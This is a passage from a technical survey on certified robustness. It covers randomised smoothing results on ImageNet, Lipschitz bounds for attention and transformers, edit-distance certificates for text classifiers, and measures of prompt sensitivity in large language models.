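For the linear classifier, this gives 0.5/100 = 0.005, which equals the true ℓ∞ distance because all its weights are equal. The sparse classifier with 100 weights of 0.5 has an ℓ2 distance of 0.2, so the conversion gives 0.2/100 = 0.002, but its true ℓ∞ distance is 0.02, ten times larger.

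On a standard ImageNet input with 150,528 values, an ℓ2 radius of 3 allows every value to change at once by about two grey levels. Covering the 8/255 limit common in attacks on CIFAR-10 would take a radius of 12.2 for an input of this size. Researchers have extended smoothing to other norms with other noise distributions, but the results below are all for Gaussian noise and the ℓ2 norm.

### Results on ImageNet

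Denoising has raised certified accuracy considerably since 2019. The table's radii are ℓ2 distances with pixel values between 0 and 1, and α is 0.001 throughout.

| System | Copies per image | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | – | 19% | 12% |
| Denoised, σ = 0.5 | 10,000 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% | – |
| Denoised, σ = 1.0 | 10,000 | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% | – |
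| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The two denoised systems with a fixed σ come from tests by Sun and colleagues, whose own system chooses σ separately for each image. This could invalidate the proof, because an attacker might change the chosen σ as well as the vote. They therefore use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ, certify its choice too, and report the smaller of the two radii. The error probabilities of the two certificates add up, so each is allowed half of α.

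Sun and colleagues' system certifies 9% to 17% more images than an earlier adaptive method at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but fewer at 2.0. At every radius in the table, one of the two fixed values of σ does better than it does. Its advantage is that it gives useful certificates at both small and large radii, whereas the fixed σ of 0.5 certifies nothing at 2.0 and the fixed σ of 1.0 lowers clean accuracy from 74.4% to 56.0%.

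The best figures come from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. A diffusion model estimates the noise imperfectly, so the cleaned image differs somewhat from the original. They searched for noise that makes these errors especially harmful and trained the classifier on the resulting images. Like Cohen and colleagues, they report accuracy at the best σ for each radius, so no single system reaches all the figures in the row. Clean accuracy is 79% for the system used up to radius 1.5 and 68% for the one used at larger radii.

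They tested only 100 ImageNet images. With so few, a certified accuracy of 74% has a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is larger than their six-point lead over the previous fine-tuned system. Their lead over LipNeXt, which certifies 22.4% at radius 1 without sampling, is far too large to be due to chance.

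## Text inputs and transformers

The certificates described so far measure perturbations with a norm, which works because an image is a fixed-length list of numbers. Text has no natural norm, because sentences vary in length and nothing lies halfway between two words. We therefore cannot change a sentence by an arbitrarily small amount and compute a slope. A function on text can still have a Lipschitz constant, since the definition only requires a distance between any two inputs, but we have to choose that distance, and our choice determines which changes count as small.

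### Distances between texts

*Edit distance*, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. It does not depend on the model, but it ignores meaning. "The drug is now approved" and "The drug is not approved" are one edit apart. In a film review, changing "good" to "great" takes four edits, as does changing it to "not good".

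*Embedding distance* measures how far apart two inputs are by comparing their embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts them. Each *token* (a word or piece of a word) gets its own embedding, and some models also produce one for a whole sentence. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) found that the Euclidean distance between the embeddings of a paraphrased question and the original correlates with the quality of the model's response.

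However, this distance depends on the model. Suppose a rewording halves the probability of the right answer, which raises the loss by log 2, or 0.69. If the two embeddings are 0.5 apart, the ratio of the change in loss to the distance is 1.4. Doubling every embedding and halving the weights that multiply them leaves the outputs unchanged, but the ratio drops to 0.7. Also, most points in a ball in embedding space correspond to no text.

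A third option is a *set of paraphrases*, which replaces the distance with a list of allowed changes, such as synonyms or different formatting. Every text these changes produce counts as close to the original, however many characters differ. This option comes closest to meeting the requirement that the true label stay fixed, but only if whoever writes the list judges the meanings correctly. A guarantee covers only the paraphrases that the list allows.

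These options can be combined. *NLP Verification* (2024) describes a method that takes the sentence "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", makes six variants, embeds all seven versions and draws a box around the embeddings. *Beyond Magic Words* (2025) defines the neighbourhood of a prompt so that any of the three can be used, and adds a version that weights changes to some parts of the prompt more heavily than changes to others.

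### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Choosing embeddings as the input solves only part of the problem, because nearly all current language models are *transformers*, and their central component, attention, has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights are a softmax of scores, and each score is the dot product of two tokens' vectors after each is multiplied by a learned matrix.

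*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) gives a short proof for tokens that are single numbers x_1, …, x_N. In the output for token i, the weight of token j is proportional to exp(a x_i x_j), where a is a nonzero learned number.

1. Set x_i to zero. All the scores are then zero, so every token gets the weight 1/N and the output is the plain average.
2. Move x_i by a tiny amount t. The score of token j changes by a × t × x_j, so the weights shift faster if the tokens are further apart.
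3. The shift also moves the output further if the tokens are further apart. The spread therefore counts twice, and the slope is 1/N + a × (variance of the tokens).
4. The variance has no upper limit, so the slope has none either.

With a = 1 and the three tokens 0, s and −s, the slope at the first token is (1 + 2s²)/3. This is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100.

Kim and his co-authors prove the same for vectors of any length and every ℓp norm. They also propose L2 attention, whose scores depend on the distance between two tokens instead of their dot product. L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if both tokens in a pair go through the same learned matrix. Their upper bound on this constant in the ℓ2 norm grows like √N × log N for N tokens.

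### Bounds for tokens of limited size

The proof needs arbitrarily large tokens, which real models don't have. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the missing global constant hardly matters in practice, because the set of possible inputs is finite and therefore bounded. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, point to normalisation layers, which rescale every vector before it reaches attention and so keep its length below some R that depends only on the model's weights. For n tokens of length at most R, they prove that the Lipschitz constant of one attention head is at most

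√3 × ‖V‖ × √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n),

where the matrix A produces the scores and V transforms the vectors that attention averages. In models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and n + 1 replaces 4n + 1.

If both matrices have norm 1 and there are 100 tokens, the bound is 39 for R = 1. For R = 15.5, roughly the average token length in one layer of the language model BERT, the bound is about 8,300. Multiplying such bounds over twelve layers would give about 10^47. Castin and colleagues also give a bound that does not grow with n, but it grows exponentially with R² and exceeds 10^211 for a single layer with R = 15.5.

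Growth with √n does occur in the worst case. Castin and colleagues constructed sequences, with one token in one place and all the others in another, for which the slope of attention layers in BERT grew at that rate. On passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles, the slope grew more slowly, at about n^(1/4). At that rate, making a text 16 times as long doubles the slope instead of quadrupling it. In the trained GPT-2 model, however, the slope could grow faster than √n, apparently because its tokens also got larger in longer texts.

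### Training transformers with an enforced constant

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, built transformers whose constant stays below a known limit throughout training. This took several changes to the standard design:

- They removed the normalisation layers, which are themselves steep near zero because they stretch very short vectors to a standard length.
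- They divided attention scores by the vector dimension d instead of √d. Attention then has a constant of at most 1 if its inputs have size 1.
- They replaced the sum in each residual connection with a weighted average, because the sum can double the constant at every layer.
- They limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step.

A small model trained on Shakespeare's works correctly predicted 60% of tokens from the preceding text, with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss of 1.29 was lower than the 1.47 of a published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been tuned carefully. The trade-off between a low bound and accuracy was much worse for a model with 145 million parameters trained on internet text.

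| Model | Training tokens | Proven bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 0.7 billion | None | 39.4% |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 0.7 billion | 10 | 21.2% |
| Weight norms up to 8 | 0.7 billion | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| Weight norms up to 16 | 2.8 billion | 10^264 | 39.5% |

The last model matches the standard design, but a bound of 10^264 is too large to certify anything useful. Even a margin of a million would give a radius far smaller than the distance between any two tokens. The true Lipschitz constant may be much lower. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, this model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard one. This is only indirect evidence of a lower constant, because it measures how large the activations are rather than how fast they change with the input.

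Even the bound of 10 is of little use for text. Newhouse and colleagues measure each vector by the root mean square of its entries and limit embeddings to size 1, so two perpendicular embeddings can be 1.4 apart. The bound therefore allows the next-token scores to change by up to 14 when one such token replaces the other. That is only slightly below 16, the most that any two lists of scores can differ in this model, because its internal vectors never exceed size 1 and it multiplies its final scores by 8.

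The paper's robustness test used small image classifiers. Two CIFAR-10 networks had the same clean accuracy, about 45%, but Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under attack. This supports enforcing Lipschitz bounds, but it does not certify robustness, and the test did not cover text.

### A certificate for edit distance

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents LipsLev, a method for certifying convolutional classifiers that read text one character at a time. It avoids both attention and embedding distance. As in the margin certificate, LipsLev divides the predicted class's lead by G, an upper bound on how much one edit can change that lead, and rounds down to a whole number of edits.

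Computing G requires a distance between the outputs of intermediate layers, which are sequences of vectors and may differ in length. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the *ERP distance*, which extends edit distance to such sequences. Inserting or deleting a vector costs its length, and replacing one vector with another costs the distance between them. They then bound each part of the network:

1. *Embedding.* One edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character's embedding. The cost is at most the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater.
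2. *Convolution.* A convolution of width q applies q weight matrices to neighbouring characters, so each vector affects q outputs, once through each matrix. The layer's constant is at most the sum of the matrices' norms.
3. *ReLU.* This has a constant of 1, as before.
4. *Output.* The network adds up the vectors at all positions, and the sum changes by no more than the ERP distance. The lead then changes by at most this distance times the dual norm of the difference between the two classes' weights.

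G is the product of these numbers. For example, suppose the embedding bound is 1.5, the matrices' norms add up to 1, and the difference between the class weights has norm 0.8. Then G = 1.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.2, and a lead of 3 certifies two edits, because 3/1.2 = 2.5, which is rounded down. During training, Abad Rocamora and colleagues divide each layer's output by its constant, which keeps G at or below 1.

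The table shows results for the norm that gave the highest certified accuracy at one edit. "Attack" is the accuracy under Charmer, an attack that edits characters.

| Dataset | Clean | Certified, 1 edit | Attack, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits | Attack, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 38.8% | 62.2% | 13.9% | 46.5% |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 69.7% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 1.8% | 26.1% |
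| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 74.6% | 31.4% | 67.4% | 5.9% | 59.8% |
| Fake-News (50 articles) | 98.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 75.3% | 79.3% |

Text has an advantage over images here because the number of possible edits is finite. A program can find the exact robust accuracy by trying every single-character change, up to 85,686 of them for an AG-News text. The result for the AG-News classifier is 62.07%, so the attack's figure of 62.2% was almost exact, while the certificate failed to certify more than a third of the robust predictions. Trying every single edit took 29 seconds per text, compared with 0.01 seconds for the certificate, and trying every pair of edits was not feasible.

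The certificate also lowers accuracy. Ordinary training on SST-2 gave 86% to 89% clean accuracy but no certified accuracy. With the enforced constant, clean accuracy fell to between 63% and 67%, and certified accuracy was 7% to 11%. A third approach, a strong penalty on G, gave 55.7% certified accuracy, but only because the classifier produced nearly the same output for every input. Its clean accuracy was 56.2%.

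LipsLev does not extend to transformers, partly because of attention and partly because of their *tokenisers*, the programs that split text into tokens. A single typo can change how a tokeniser splits a word, and nobody has bounded the effect. Another problem is that a single edit can change what a text means, yet a certificate for one edit guarantees that the classifier gives the same answer for "now approved" and "not approved".

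Randomised smoothing can also provide edit-distance certificates for any base classifier. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes tokens at random from copies of the text and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on those copies. If someone replaces r tokens and the method deletes each token with probability p, it deletes all the replaced tokens with probability p^r, and the remaining text is unaffected by the change. Each class's share of the vote can therefore change by at most 1 − p^r. For p = 0.9 and r = 2 this is 0.19, so a class that leads by more than 0.38 keeps its lead. But at this deletion rate, the base classifier receives only about a tenth of the text.

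### Rewording prompts for large language models

For large language models, researchers mostly rely on sampled measures. They reword or reformat a prompt and record how the output changes.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, come closest to measuring a slope. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets into 12 templates with the same meaning, and recorded the log-probability that a model gave to the correct answer. A change in this number is a change in cross-entropy loss with the sign reversed. They tested 11 models with at most about four billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. For each pair of prompts, they compared the change with

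gradient norm × distance between hidden states,

where the hidden states are the vectors inside the model at a chosen layer.

They call this product an upper bound, but the true change can be larger because the product uses the gradient at only one of the two prompts. In the linear example, the product is 0.27 for the shortest step to the decision boundary, but the loss rises by 0.38. The approximation is reliable only for small distances, and in Llama3.2-3B the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last.

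Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier gathers images of the same class together. The comparison is not quite fair because they scaled only the image classifier's vectors to length 1, so some of the growth could reflect longer vectors. Within each model family, the product averaged over layers rose with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of sensitivity to templates, but each family had only two or three models.

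Their other tests show that edit distance and hidden-state distance can rank perturbations differently. On open-ended instructions, typos in one to three words moved the hidden states of Qwen1.5-4B further than replacing one to three words with synonyms. A typo usually takes fewer edits than a synonym but disrupts the tokens more.

Other measures compare a model's behavior across versions of a prompt without using a distance. *Brittlebench* (2026) applies changes that preserve meaning to the questions in existing benchmarks. Performance fell by up to about 21%, and the changes accounted for up to half of the variance in performance. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compares 50 open models across five templates. Its score is the average percentage change in *interactions*, the joint effects of groups of words on the output, so it can detect a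 change even when the answer stays the same. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) records whether a model answers each rewording correctly and tests how well other programs can predict the result.

| Measure | What it records | Use of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Chu | Change in log-probability | Multiplies the gradient norm by hidden-state distance |
| Interaction-based sensitivity | Percentage change in interactions | None |
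| *Brittlebench* | Change in benchmark performance | None |
| *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* | Right or wrong answers | Not part of the score |

Unlike ε-empirical noise insensitivity for images, none of these scores divides a change by a distance. One could divide Liu and Chu's change in log-probability by the number of edits, but if every model gets the same rewordings, the divisors are the same for every model and only give more weight to rewordings with few edits. Hidden-state distances would differ between models, so dividing by them could make a model look less sensitive merely because its internal vectors are longer.
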